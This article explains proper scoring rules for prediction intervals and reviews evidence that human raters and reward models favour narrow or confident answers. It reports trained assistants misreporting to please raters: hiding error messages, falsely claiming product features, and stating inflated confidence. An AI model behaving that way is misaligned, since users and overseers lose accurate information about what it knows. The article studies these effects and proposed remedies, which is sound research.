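# Which scoring rules keep reward-trained models from giving prediction intervals that are too narrow

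## What makes a stated range honest, and how can training make it dishonest?

A prediction interval is a range stated to contain an unknown quantity with a given probability, such as 90%. Forecasters have long used such ranges for weather, inflation and wind power, and people now ask language models for them too, to predict things like project costs, patient arrivals and future prices. Readers take the width of a range as a sign of how much remains unknown. But developers train language models by rewarding some answers over others, and a reward that favours narrow ranges will teach a model to give them even when it lacks the knowledge to support them. Scoring rules, which are formulas that grade a forecast once the outcome is known, can be used to set the reward so that a model gets the highest expected reward by stating an honest range.

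### Quantiles, coverage and sharpness

Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow's peak demand on a town's electricity grid is normally distributed with a mean of 100 megawatts and a standard deviation of 10. That belief fixes every quantile (the value below which a given share of the probability lies). The 5% quantile is about 83.6 and the 95% quantile about 116.4, each 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, so the range between them holds 90% of the probability. This 90% is the interval's nominal level, written as 1 − α, where α is the permitted share of misses, here 10%.

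Many other ranges also hold 90% of the probability, such as "anything below 112.8". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) follows the usual convention of using the central interval, whose ends are the quantiles at α/2 and 1 − α/2, so that misses split evenly between the two sides. A forecaster asked for a 90% interval is then honest if she reports her own 5% and 95% quantiles.

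To judge whether a language model's range is honest, we need something to treat as the model's belief. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a language model implicitly encodes a distribution over the possible answers to a question. On this reading, a range is honest if its ends match the quantiles of that distribution. The distribution is an imperfect substitute for belief because, according to the same paper, later training often collapses it onto a single dominant answer.

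Honesty is also not the same as being right. A forecaster with bad information can report her quantiles faithfully and miss far too often. What an outsider can check is coverage, the share of intervals that turn out to contain the true value. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which for intervals means coverage equal to the nominal level. If the forecaster's belief about the grid is correct, the coverage of any range she might state follows from the normal distribution:

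| Stated range | Width | Chance of containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 140 | 80 | 99.99% |
| 83.6 to 116.4 | 33 | 90% |
| 90 to 110 | 20 | 68% |
| 95 to 105 | 10 | 38% |
| 99 to 101 | 2 | 8% |

She could label any of these ranges "90%", and one day's demand would rarely reveal a false label. Even ten days might not, because a forecaster who always states 90 to 110 still has about a one-in-eight chance of capturing at least nine of the ten outcomes.

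Sharpness is how narrow the stated intervals are, whatever the outcome. Sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because a forecaster can state a narrow interval without knowing anything. As *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) points out, a forecast with all its probability on one point would be perfectly sharp and probably badly calibrated. For example, a forecast of exactly 100 megawatts will almost never be correct.

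A forecaster can also be calibrated without giving any useful information. If she states a range from minus infinity to plus infinity on nine days out of ten, and a single absurd value on the tenth, she achieves the 90% coverage she promised, but nobody learns anything about the grid. Statisticians use this trick as a warning. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "trivial predictor" that cycles through infinite and empty sets on a fixed schedule, so its coverage error returns to zero at the end of every cycle. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a random version, which returns the set of all possible values with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise.

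More sensible forecasters can also be calibrated yet differ a good deal in how informative their ranges are. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds in which a computer first drew a number from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that number, with standard deviation 1. One forecaster knew the first number and stated the correct distribution. Another ignored it and stated the same broad distribution every time. Two more knew it but distorted it in different ways. All four forecasters' 90% intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.7% of the outcomes, but their widths differed. The average width was 3.29 for the forecaster who stated the correct distribution, 4.65 for the one who ignored the first number, and 3.62 and 3.68 for the other two. Gneiting and his colleagues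 therefore propose that all forecasting should aim to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which means giving the narrowest ranges that are still calibrated.

### Scoring rules, and what "proper" means

Coverage and width are separate measures, but training requires a single number. A scoring rule provides it by assigning one score to each pair of forecast and outcome. However, rules that look sensible can reward dishonest answers.

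One possible rule gives one point if the range contains the outcome and subtracts a hundredth of a point for every megawatt of width. With the belief above, the forecaster maximises her expected score by stating 83.4 to 116.6, which is almost exactly the honest interval. This match is a coincidence. If her standard deviation were 20, the range with the highest expected score would contain the outcome only 76% of the time. At 40, she would do best by stating the single value 100, because each megawatt of width would lose her more points than the added chance of a hit would gain. As her uncertainty grew, her best range would at first widen, though by less than honesty requires, and then narrow once the standard deviation passed about 24.

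Gneiting and Raftery give an example of the same failure. They simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process whose uncertainty changed from step to step, and compared several kinds of 95% interval. One kind followed the true quantiles. Another had the smallest average width possible at 95% coverage. Both covered about 95% of the outcomes, with average widths of 4.00 and 3.79, so anyone who wanted the narrowest calibrated intervals and checked only these averages would choose the second. But those intervals shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest, and made up the lost coverage on the easy cases. The true quantiles did better on the interval score, a proper score for ranges, with an average penalty of 9.55 against 10.64.

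A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, whatever that belief is. The hit-and-width rule is not proper, because honesty was nearly the best strategy at a standard deviation of 10 but a poor one at 40. Under a proper score for intervals, the forecaster with a standard deviation of 10 expects to do no better with 95 to 105, or with 60 to 140, than with her honest range of 83.6 to 116.4. If her standard deviation rises to 40, her best range widens to about 34 to 166. A rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score than the truth. Without that stricter requirement, a rule that gave every report the same score would count as proper, though it would be useless. For quantiles and intervals, where the forecaster reports only part of what she believes, statisticians usually say "consistent" instead of "proper".

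Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster with mistaken beliefs will still miss too often, even when she follows her best strategy. Properness also depends on the whole reward, so adding a second reward that depends on the range may make the total improper even though the first part is proper.

### Two sources of reward for a language model

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers to a question, a program assigns each answer a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. The usual name for the direction of that update is the policy gradient (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026), where "policy" means the probabilities with which the model picks its outputs. Over many rounds, the model comes to give the interval widths that received higher rewards, without anyone having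 to tell it which width is right.

Often the number comes from people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human judgments of its answers and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The human judgments are mostly comparisons, because raters find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

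P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The fitting step then sets the rewards to make the observed choices likely. Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that differ only in the width of the range, and choose the narrower one 60% of the time. The reward difference that reproduces those choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the narrower answer. The raters' mild preference has become a width bonus, a part of the reward that rises as the stated range narrows, whatever the outcome.

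Training can then turn the raters' mild preference for the narrow answer into a strong habit in the model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model. With a penalty of weight τ, the ideal end point of training multiplies the starting odds of one answer against another by e raised to the reward difference divided by τ. If three raters in five prefer the narrow answer, the reward difference is 0.41, and a τ of 0.1 raises the odds of that answer by a factor of about 58. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end by giving the narrow one 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the ideal end point, and a larger τ would weaken the effect.

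The reward can also come from a known outcome. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the common form, in which a verification function replaces the reward model and the language model earns a reward only for verifiably correct answers. Puri and colleagues point out that this makes guessing the best strategy for a model that is unsure. They describe a remedy in which the model states a confidence alongside its answer and the reward includes a proper score for that confidence. A developer can treat ranges in much the same way, by scoring the two stated ends against the recorded value with a proper score for intervals.

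This requires a recorded value. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that in forecasting, the target becomes visible only after the forecast is made. Developers can train on past events instead, but the model may have already seen the outcomes in its pretraining text. For many everyday estimates, nobody ever records the answer.

### How narrowness can earn reward without being paid for

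Suppose the model shortens its range for the grid from 83.6–116.4 to 95–105 megawatts. The range is now 23 megawatts narrower, but its chance of missing the outcome rises from 10% to 62%. A proper score rewards the narrower width but penalizes the extra misses more, so the change lowers the model's expected score. A rater usually sees the width immediately and the outcome later or never. If the outcome cannot affect the rating, the extra misses go unpenalized, and even a slight average preference for narrow ranges gives the shorter range a higher expected reward.

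This worry assumes that raters prefer, on average, the narrower of two otherwise equal answers, and that they judge without knowing the outcome. The second assumption fails when raters can look up the answer. Someone who knows the height of a mountain will mark down a narrow range that excludes it. The worry applies much more to forecasts and to estimates with no reference answer available. Learning the outcome can even reverse a judgment. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) found that most participants considered the expert with the narrower range more certain, but rated that expert's forecast as more wrong after learning of an outcome outside the range.

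When raters see only part of what happened, training on their preferences can favour behaviour that looks good to them over behaviour that is good. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a rater who forms a belief about what happened from incomplete observations and prefers whatever seems better under that belief. In the paper's simplest example, an assistant installing software learns to hide error messages, because a rater who sees no error assumes that all went well. Similarly, a narrow range can earn a better rating if the rater takes it as a sign of knowledge that she cannot check.

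Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, observed the effect in training. They fine-tuned small Llama models as shopping assistants, with a larger Llama model playing both the customer and the rater. When the rater judged each conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the customer's actual benefit fell, eventually below zero, so the customer would have done better to buy nothing. One trained assistant falsely claimed that products had a feature the customer had asked for. When the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before judging, satisfaction and benefit rose together. The raters in training were simulated and the task involved no numerical ranges, so the result supports the worry that judging too early can reward the wrong thing, but leaves open whether real raters like narrow intervals.

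Using a proper score in one part of training does not remove the problem by itself either. Lambert describes current practice as a sequence of stages that includes both preference tuning and rewards for verifiable answers. A model may learn honest widths from recorded outcomes, and then raters, or a reward model fitted to their choices, may reward it for narrowing its intervals in a later stage.

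## Do people prefer narrow ranges to accurate ones?

Human ratings can produce a width bonus only if people like narrow ranges, a preference psychologists have studied since at least 1990. In three studies in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants ranked estimates of various quantities by preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the questions, about the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and the correct number, 159. Asked which estimate was better, 90% chose the first, although only the second contains 159.

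*Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) describes an early version of the task, in which participants imagined being a senator who asks two aides for quick estimates and later compares them with the truth. They then said which aide they would rather consult in future. One question asked how much the US federal government spent on education in 1987. Aide A answered 20 to 40 billion dollars, aide B answered 18 to 20 billion, and the true figure was 22.5 billion. Most people preferred aide B, even though B's range missed the true figure. The instructions matter for interpreting this result, because neither aide had promised that the range would contain the answer with any particular probability, and participants were choosing a source of useful estimates rather than marking answers right or wrong.

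Yaniv and Foster explained such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give the 1995 formula as

L = |t − m| / g + α ln(g)

where t is the true value, m the midpoint of the range and g its width. (The α here is a weight on width and has nothing to do with the permitted share of misses.) A lower L means a better estimate. The first term divides the error by the width, so a miss counts for more when the range claimed more precision. The second term charges for width, and the logarithm makes each doubling of the range cost the same. Isengildina and Mattos report a fitted α of 0.74, which gives these scores:

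| Question and truth | Range | Error ÷ width | 0.74 × ln(width) | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN members, 159 | 140 to 150 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 3.10 |
| UN members, 159 | 50 to 300 | 0.06 | 4.09 | 4.15 |
| Education, $22.5 billion | 18 to 20 | 1.75 | 0.51 | 2.26 |
| Education, $22.5 billion | 20 to 40 | 0.38 | 2.22 | 2.59 |
| UN members, 159 | 120 to 140 | 1.45 | 2.22 | 3.67 |
| UN members, 159 | 130 to 132 | 14.00 | 0.51 | 14.51 |

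The formula matches the majority's choice in the first two pairs. The last pair, which Yaniv and Foster use to illustrate the error term, shows that the formula doesn't reward narrowness without limit. Both intervals miss equally badly, but the narrower one scores far worse. Even so, if the forecaster's belief follows a normal distribution, the width with the best average score under this rule contains the true value less than half the time. Other formulas that traded off error against width fitted the rankings almost as well, so the evidence supports the trade-off more strongly than this exact formula.

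The formula also gives a range no extra credit for containing the truth. L changes smoothly as the outcome moves away from the midpoint, with no jump at the edge of the range. Isengildina and Mattos tested whether containing the truth matters to people by asking 39 economics students to imagine owning shares and choose between price forecasts at different fees. From these choices, they estimated how much the students valued each forecast, given its width and the eventual share price. The students valued forecasts that contained the price at $33.32 on average and forecasts that missed it at $26.86. In a regression that also accounted for width and the size of the error, containing the price added about $4 to a forecast's value.

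Width mattered to these students too, but how much is very uncertain. If the value of a forecast falls with the logarithm of its width, the regression implies that a range would have to shrink about thirtyfold to make up for losing the $4. If the value falls linearly with width, shrinking the range by $1.67 would be enough. Isengildina and Mattos preferred the linear version because it fitted better, but they also concluded that coverage was the most important of the characteristics they measured. That ranking is tentative because the study had only 39 students and a single reference forecast. Still, it is evidence against interpreting the United Nations result as indifference to whether a range is right.

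### The ranges people state themselves

If listeners like narrow ranges, speakers may learn to supply them. In 1997, Yaniv and Foster studied speakers by asking 131 people, split into three groups, the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing a range from scales that ran from very coarse to exact. The second group gave 95% intervals. The third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

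The 95% intervals contained the truth 43% of the time, the plus-or-minus ranges 45%, and the conversational ranges 55%. Without the coarsest scale, which always included the answer, the figure for conversational ranges was 46%. None of the 43 people in the second group was calibrated. To reach 95% coverage, the best of them would have had to make every interval five times as wide, and the median person 17 times. Even the fivefold correction would turn an estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States into 80 to 380 million.

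Other researchers have found much the same. Yaniv and Foster cite a study by Alpert and Raiffa in which students' 98% intervals missed the correct answer 42% of the time. They also cite one by Russo and Schoemaker in which business managers answered questions about their own industries, and their 90% intervals contained the correct answer between 38% and 58% of the time. Moore and Healy summarise several studies in which 90% intervals contained the correct answer less than half the time.

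The usual explanation for ranges that are too narrow is that people are overconfident about what they know. Yaniv and Foster suspected that people also narrow their ranges to be informative. People who had to state 95% intervals did not give significantly wider ranges than people who answered a friend. When Yaniv and Foster showed students in class how wide a calibrated interval would have to be, the students often objected that such an estimate would be worthless.

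Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) offer more direct evidence. Their respondents chose how precise to make their answers, and often gave answers more precise than their own confidence supported, particularly when they knew little, so overconfidence can't fully explain the excess precision. Ackerman and Goldsmith propose that speakers try to be both confident enough and informative enough, and that someone with little knowledge can't do both. Their results also suggest that people in this position will answer "don't know" if that option is available.

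The ranges in the 1997 studies still indicated how large people's errors were likely to be. Across questions, the correlation between the width of a person's range and the size of the error averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, and the typical error was about as large as the range was wide. A listener could reasonably have taken "4 to 5 hours" as a sign that the speaker might be off by an hour, but not as a range with a 95% chance of containing the true answer.

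### Can a narrow guess be reasonable?

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern defend people who give ranges like these. They argue that someone who answers a question under uncertainty is making a guess, and that a guess should be broad enough to be accurate and narrow enough to be informative. In their example, someone asks who will win the Republican nomination. "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be right than "Trump", but "Trump" is more informative. Which one a person guesses depends on how she weighs accuracy against informativeness. She can therefore give a narrow range while knowing that it may well be wrong. If so, a low hit rate doesn't show that she was overconfident.

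A similar defence applies to the people who judge ranges. Suppose each United Nations estimate stands for a normal curve centred on the middle of the range, and each range holds 43% of its curve's probability, as people's ranges typically do. At the true value of 159, the curve for "140 to 150" is about seven times as high as the curve for "50 to 300". The narrow estimate missed, but it put more probability near the truth, so someone choosing an adviser could sensibly prefer the person who gave it. If each range instead holds 90%, the conclusion reverses, because the wide estimate's curve is then more than 1,500 times as high at 159 as the narrow one's.

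People seem to give credit for a bold prediction that nearly comes true. In one experiment, 105 students at the University of California, San Diego imagined that two classmates had predicted the height of the next person to enter the room. One said over 6 feet 8 inches and the other said under. The person turned out to be 6 feet 7. Among students who only made a choice, 56% considered the first classmate, who was wrong, the better predictor. Among those who also had to explain their choice, almost 40% did. When the dividing line was 5 feet 8 and the person was 5 feet 7, few students chose the classmate who was wrong. A second experiment, with 113 students and two theories of earthquakes, gave similar results. These predictions had only one boundary, so the experiments are evidence about boldness in general more than about the width of a range.

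This defence is weaker when someone asks for a 90% interval, because that person has already decided how to trade accuracy against informativeness. The forecaster only has to report her 5% and 95% quantiles, and a shorter range is a wrong answer even if it would have been a good guess in conversation. Dorst and Mandelkern may well be right about why people's 95% intervals are too narrow. But their argument does more to show that these people aren't irrational than to justify the "95%" label, because a reader who relies on that figure will be surprised just as often whatever the speaker's reason for narrowing the range.

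The argument is stronger for ranges without a stated coverage level. If someone asks how long a drive will take and hears "4 to 5 hours", nobody has promised how often such a range will be right, so the speaker and listener need some shared understanding of how often it should be.

### What width suggests about the forecaster

Before the outcome is known, listeners can only guess how much a forecaster knows, and many judge by the width of the predicted range. *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments in which 923 participants saw forecasts from two fictional teams of climate scientists. In one example, the first team predicted a temperature rise of 1.1 to 6.4 degrees Celsius and the second a rise of 2.2 to 5.4 degrees. The second range lies entirely inside the first, so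 it can't be more likely to contain the outcome.

The participants' answers depended on the question. Most people picked the wide forecast when asked which one conveyed more uncertainty. When asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct, they were divided, and only about 40% gave the logically right answer, the wide range. The other 60% did not all favour the narrow range, because some participants could also call the two equal.

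Teigen and colleagues' participants also tended to see the narrower range as more certain, though the study found that this tendency can be reversed. In the first experiment, 250 people read two geologists' forecasts of how far lava would flow from a volcano. The narrow forecast was 25 to 35 kilometres, and the wide one had an upper limit of 55. About 88% judged the geologist with the narrow forecast more certain, and 87% thought this geologist had the more advanced prediction model. Telling participants that both geologists considered 30 kilometres the most likely distance made no difference.

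Their second experiment attached probabilities to the ranges. One geologist gave a 50% chance that floodwater would reach between 4 and 7 kilometres from a river, and the other gave a 90% chance of between 2 and 9 kilometres. This time, 87% of the 248 participants judged the geologist with the wider range more certain, and 58% thought this geologist had the more advanced model. It appears that people can judge confidence by a stated probability instead of by the width of the range.

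The probabilities had much less effect on how people judged the forecasts after the outcome. The flood always ended outside the narrow range and inside the wide one or at its edge. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), people rated the wide forecast 6.06 on average and the narrow one 3.17. Yet a 50% range should miss half the time, and both forecasts could have come from the same belief about the flood.

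The size of a miss mattered too, though less regularly than the Yaniv and Foster formula implies. Participants judged the narrow lava forecast less wrong when the flow reached 45 kilometres than when it reached 55 or 65, but their judgments of the last two did not differ significantly. They judged an outcome at the upper limit of the wide range to be at least as well predicted as one nearer the middle. People seem to treat the edge of a range as the line between right and wrong, and to give some weight to how far past it the outcome falls.

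Seeming knowledgeable also helps an adviser attract clients. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances of various stocks rising. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. The students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments, and the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed in the two that tested this. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, which Sah and colleagues (2013) describe as the hypothesis that more confidence increases credibility.

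In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran one experiment in which advisers competed to sell their advice and another in which each adviser had their own customer. The advisers were overconfident in both settings, and more so when they competed. Overconfidence also helped them sell their advice. This is the closest human parallel to training on preferences, because customers' preference for confident advice can lead advisers to sound more confident than they otherwise would.

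### Evidence that people accept uncertain advice

Much of this research leaves open whether listeners dislike advisers who sound unsure or advisers who confidently describe an event as uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. Advisers who said they were "not sure" got worse ratings than confident ones, but advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability were not judged more harshly for doing so. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain.

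Besides general liking, participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. Under the confidence heuristic, an uncertain adviser should score lower on these qualities.

People's ratings of advice can differ from what they do with it, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023) went on to measure behaviour in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, which reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Participants first made their own predictions, mostly about basketball, baseball or American football games. They then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, and in most of the studies chose whether to submit that guess or their own. Accurate predictions earned small bonuses. Everyone saw the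 same best guess, but some participants also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance that two teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total.

The interval made people slightly more likely to follow the advice, by about 3 percentage points on average in the sports studies. The difference went in that direction in 11 of the 12 studies and was statistically significant in seven. Showing participants how the adviser had done in earlier games didn't change the difference.

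In one study, some participants received guesses from a reasonable model, and others received the same guesses with a random error of five to eight hits added or subtracted. People followed the good advice more often, but adding an interval raised their trust in both kinds by about the same amount. An interval can therefore make advice more persuasive whether or not it is based on any knowledge.

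Most of these studies compared a range with no range, so they provide little evidence on whether people prefer narrow ranges to wide ones. Only the twelfth study also compared two widths. Its 1,959 participants estimated how many of 100 people had given a certain answer to questions such as whether they preferred politics to sports. Some saw only an adviser's best guess, some also saw a 75% interval, and others saw the guess with a 95% interval. Participants chose the adviser's guess over their own 34.8% of the time with no interval, 40.6% with the 75% interval and 40.8% with the 95% interval, with no detectable difference between the two widths.

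That equality may result from two opposing effects. Seeing the interval made people more likely to follow the adviser mainly when their own guess fell outside it. Among those outside the 95% interval, showing it raised the share who followed the adviser from 36.3% to 46.3%. Among those inside it, the share fell slightly, from 31.7% to 28.2%, which could be chance. The wider interval had a slightly larger effect on each person outside it, but fewer people were outside it. In this study, 80.5% of guesses fell outside the 75% interval and 69.1% outside the 95% one.

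Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may value an interval as a sign that the adviser has thought sensibly about uncertainty, and may care less about how much uncertainty it expresses. They limit this to intervals that aren't too narrow or too wide to be informative. Their own intervals stayed well within that limit, with the 75% intervals extending 5 or 6 points either side of the best guess and the 95% intervals between 7 and 10. By comparison, the wide United Nations estimate was 25 times as wide as the narrow one.

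### When the preference appears

These findings conflict less once studies that showed ranges side by side are separated from those that showed one range at a time. When people see a narrow range beside a wide one, they tend to think the narrow one reflects more knowledge, as they did with the climate and lava forecasts. People seem to have trouble telling whether a single range is too wide, and the twelfth Gaertig and Simmons study, which showed ranges alone, found no penalty for width. Side-by-side judgment seems to make width easy to notice, but it doesn't favour certainty in general, since people choosing directly between two advisers favoured the uncertain one. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because no experiment here showed the same pair of ranges both together and separately.

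Knowing the outcome makes raters favor the wide range more, especially when they are asked who was correct. The lava and flood forecasts show this clearly, and the students who valued share-price forecasts also paid extra for ranges that contained the price. The effect is much smaller when raters are asked which estimate is better or whom to consult next, as with the United Nations and the senator's aides. A rater who knows the answer can still reward a narrow range that misses it, particularly if the alternative seems uselessly wide.

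Saying "I'm not sure" also lowers people's opinions of an adviser, while giving a numerical range generally doesn't. Rude (2023) asks whether the kind of uncertainty people perceive could reconcile the two sets of findings. An expert could know the number of countries in the United Nations, so a wide range looks like ignorance, whereas a single exact number may look naive for the score of tomorrow's game, which nobody can know. If that is right, raters should penalize wide but well-calibrated ranges more for obscure facts than for forecasts, but the two lines of research differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

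None of these experiments included the comparison that matters most for training, which is between two ranges of different widths labeled with the same probability. A rater may face this choice because a model that learns to shorten its ranges can still label them 90% intervals. The flood experiment gave its two ranges different probabilities, and most of the others gave none. If both ranges were calibrated, the rater would have good reason to choose the narrower one, so the mistake would be in trusting the label.

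## Do reward models learn to favour confident answers?

Raters' choices usually reach a language model through a reward model, so raters' liking for confident answers affects training only if the reward model learns it. Recent reward models have clearly learned to favour confident wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one then leading RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer. They took questions with known answers from four benchmarks and wrote each answer in a plain version ("The answer is …") and a hedged version ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …").

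They argue that an unbiased reward model, if it can answer the question, should rank the four combinations like this:

correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

A reward model should score any correct answer above any wrong one. Hedging may lower the score of a correct answer, but it should raise the score of a wrong one, because a reader who sees the hedge is more likely to check the answer.

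The five models departed from this ranking in two ways. They usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without a hedge than when it was hedged. They also picked the correct answer over a wrong one less often when the correct one was hedged, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

| Reward model | Wrong answers that scored higher with a hedge, by benchmark | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Loss after repair |
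|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

An unbiased model would score well above 50% in the second column. The only result above 50% came from AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers.

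The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the reward models could identify the right answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could identify the right answer and 98.6% when it couldn't.

### Removing the hedge penalty

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the score from them. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and scaled the difference to length one. The result is a direction p that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every new answer:

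h′ = h − (p · h) p

This repair needs no retraining, and it nearly eliminated the accuracy loss (last column of the table). Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after. The repaired models still tended to favour plain wording on questions they could answer, but they tended to favour hedged wording on questions they couldn't.

The method worked less well on confidence labels. In a second test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether the reward models favoured higher labels on the questions they could answer. Completely removing the label directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. In those two models, the directions apparently contained information about correctness as well as bias. Removing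 them at half strength avoided these drops.

All these questions had checkable answers. Forecasts are harder to test this way because nobody can check the answers yet. Fein and colleagues also did not study how much of the bias language models learn during training.

### Where the bias comes from

Two years earlier, in *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had traced the bias to the raters. They searched the human preference data behind the open DeBERTa reward model that Fein and colleagues later retested, and found that raters disliked hedges but did not favour emphasis. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

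The reward model showed the same order of preference, but much more strongly. On questions about capital cities, plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for converting rewards into choices, a gap of 5.89 means raters would choose the plain answer over the hedged one 99.7% of the time. The actual raters chose plain texts only about 9% more often. Some of that difference may arise because real pairs of answers differ in many ways besides a hedge, which dilutes the hedge's effect. But the difference is consistent with a reward model turning a slight dislike of hedging into a nearly absolute one.

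Plain statements sound confident to readers. When Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on an AI's answer or look it up, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. A model can therefore gain most of the trust that emphatic answers get just by dropping its hedges.

Raters may also fail to notice errors in confident text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings, though this may be because better answers sound more assertive.

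Raters favour confident answers in some preference datasets but not in others. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for the features that predict raters' choices in seven datasets, after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. In HH-RLHF, a set of conversations from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. On Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points. But in PRISM, where many conversations concerned controversial subjects, asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points. Whether a reward model favours confident answers will therefore depend partly on which data its developers chose.

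### From the reward to the trained model

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence. They took answers from an earlier version of RewardBench and added "Confidence:" and a random score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. In two of their tests, the reward models compared two copies of the same answer with different scores. They favoured the copy with the high score, whether raters had chosen or rejected the answer. In another test, the good answer had the low score and the bad answer had the high one, and the reward models picked the bad answer much more often than they did without the scores.

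Language models' stated confidence varied widely before they were trained on human preferences, but clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. The first fine-tunes the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 points compared with ordinary training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The second repair leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

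r = r̂ + 2 (r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1 and an answer scores 2, stating a confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of 2.8 and stating 0.1 gives 1.2. If the answer scores 0 instead, stating 0.9 gives −0.8 and stating 0.1 gives 0.8.

Both repairs improved calibration in the experiments, but the second formula is not a proper score. Its reward is linear in s, so if a model's expected performance is even slightly better than average, claiming complete confidence maximizes its expected reward. Long enough training could push the model's stated confidence to the extremes.

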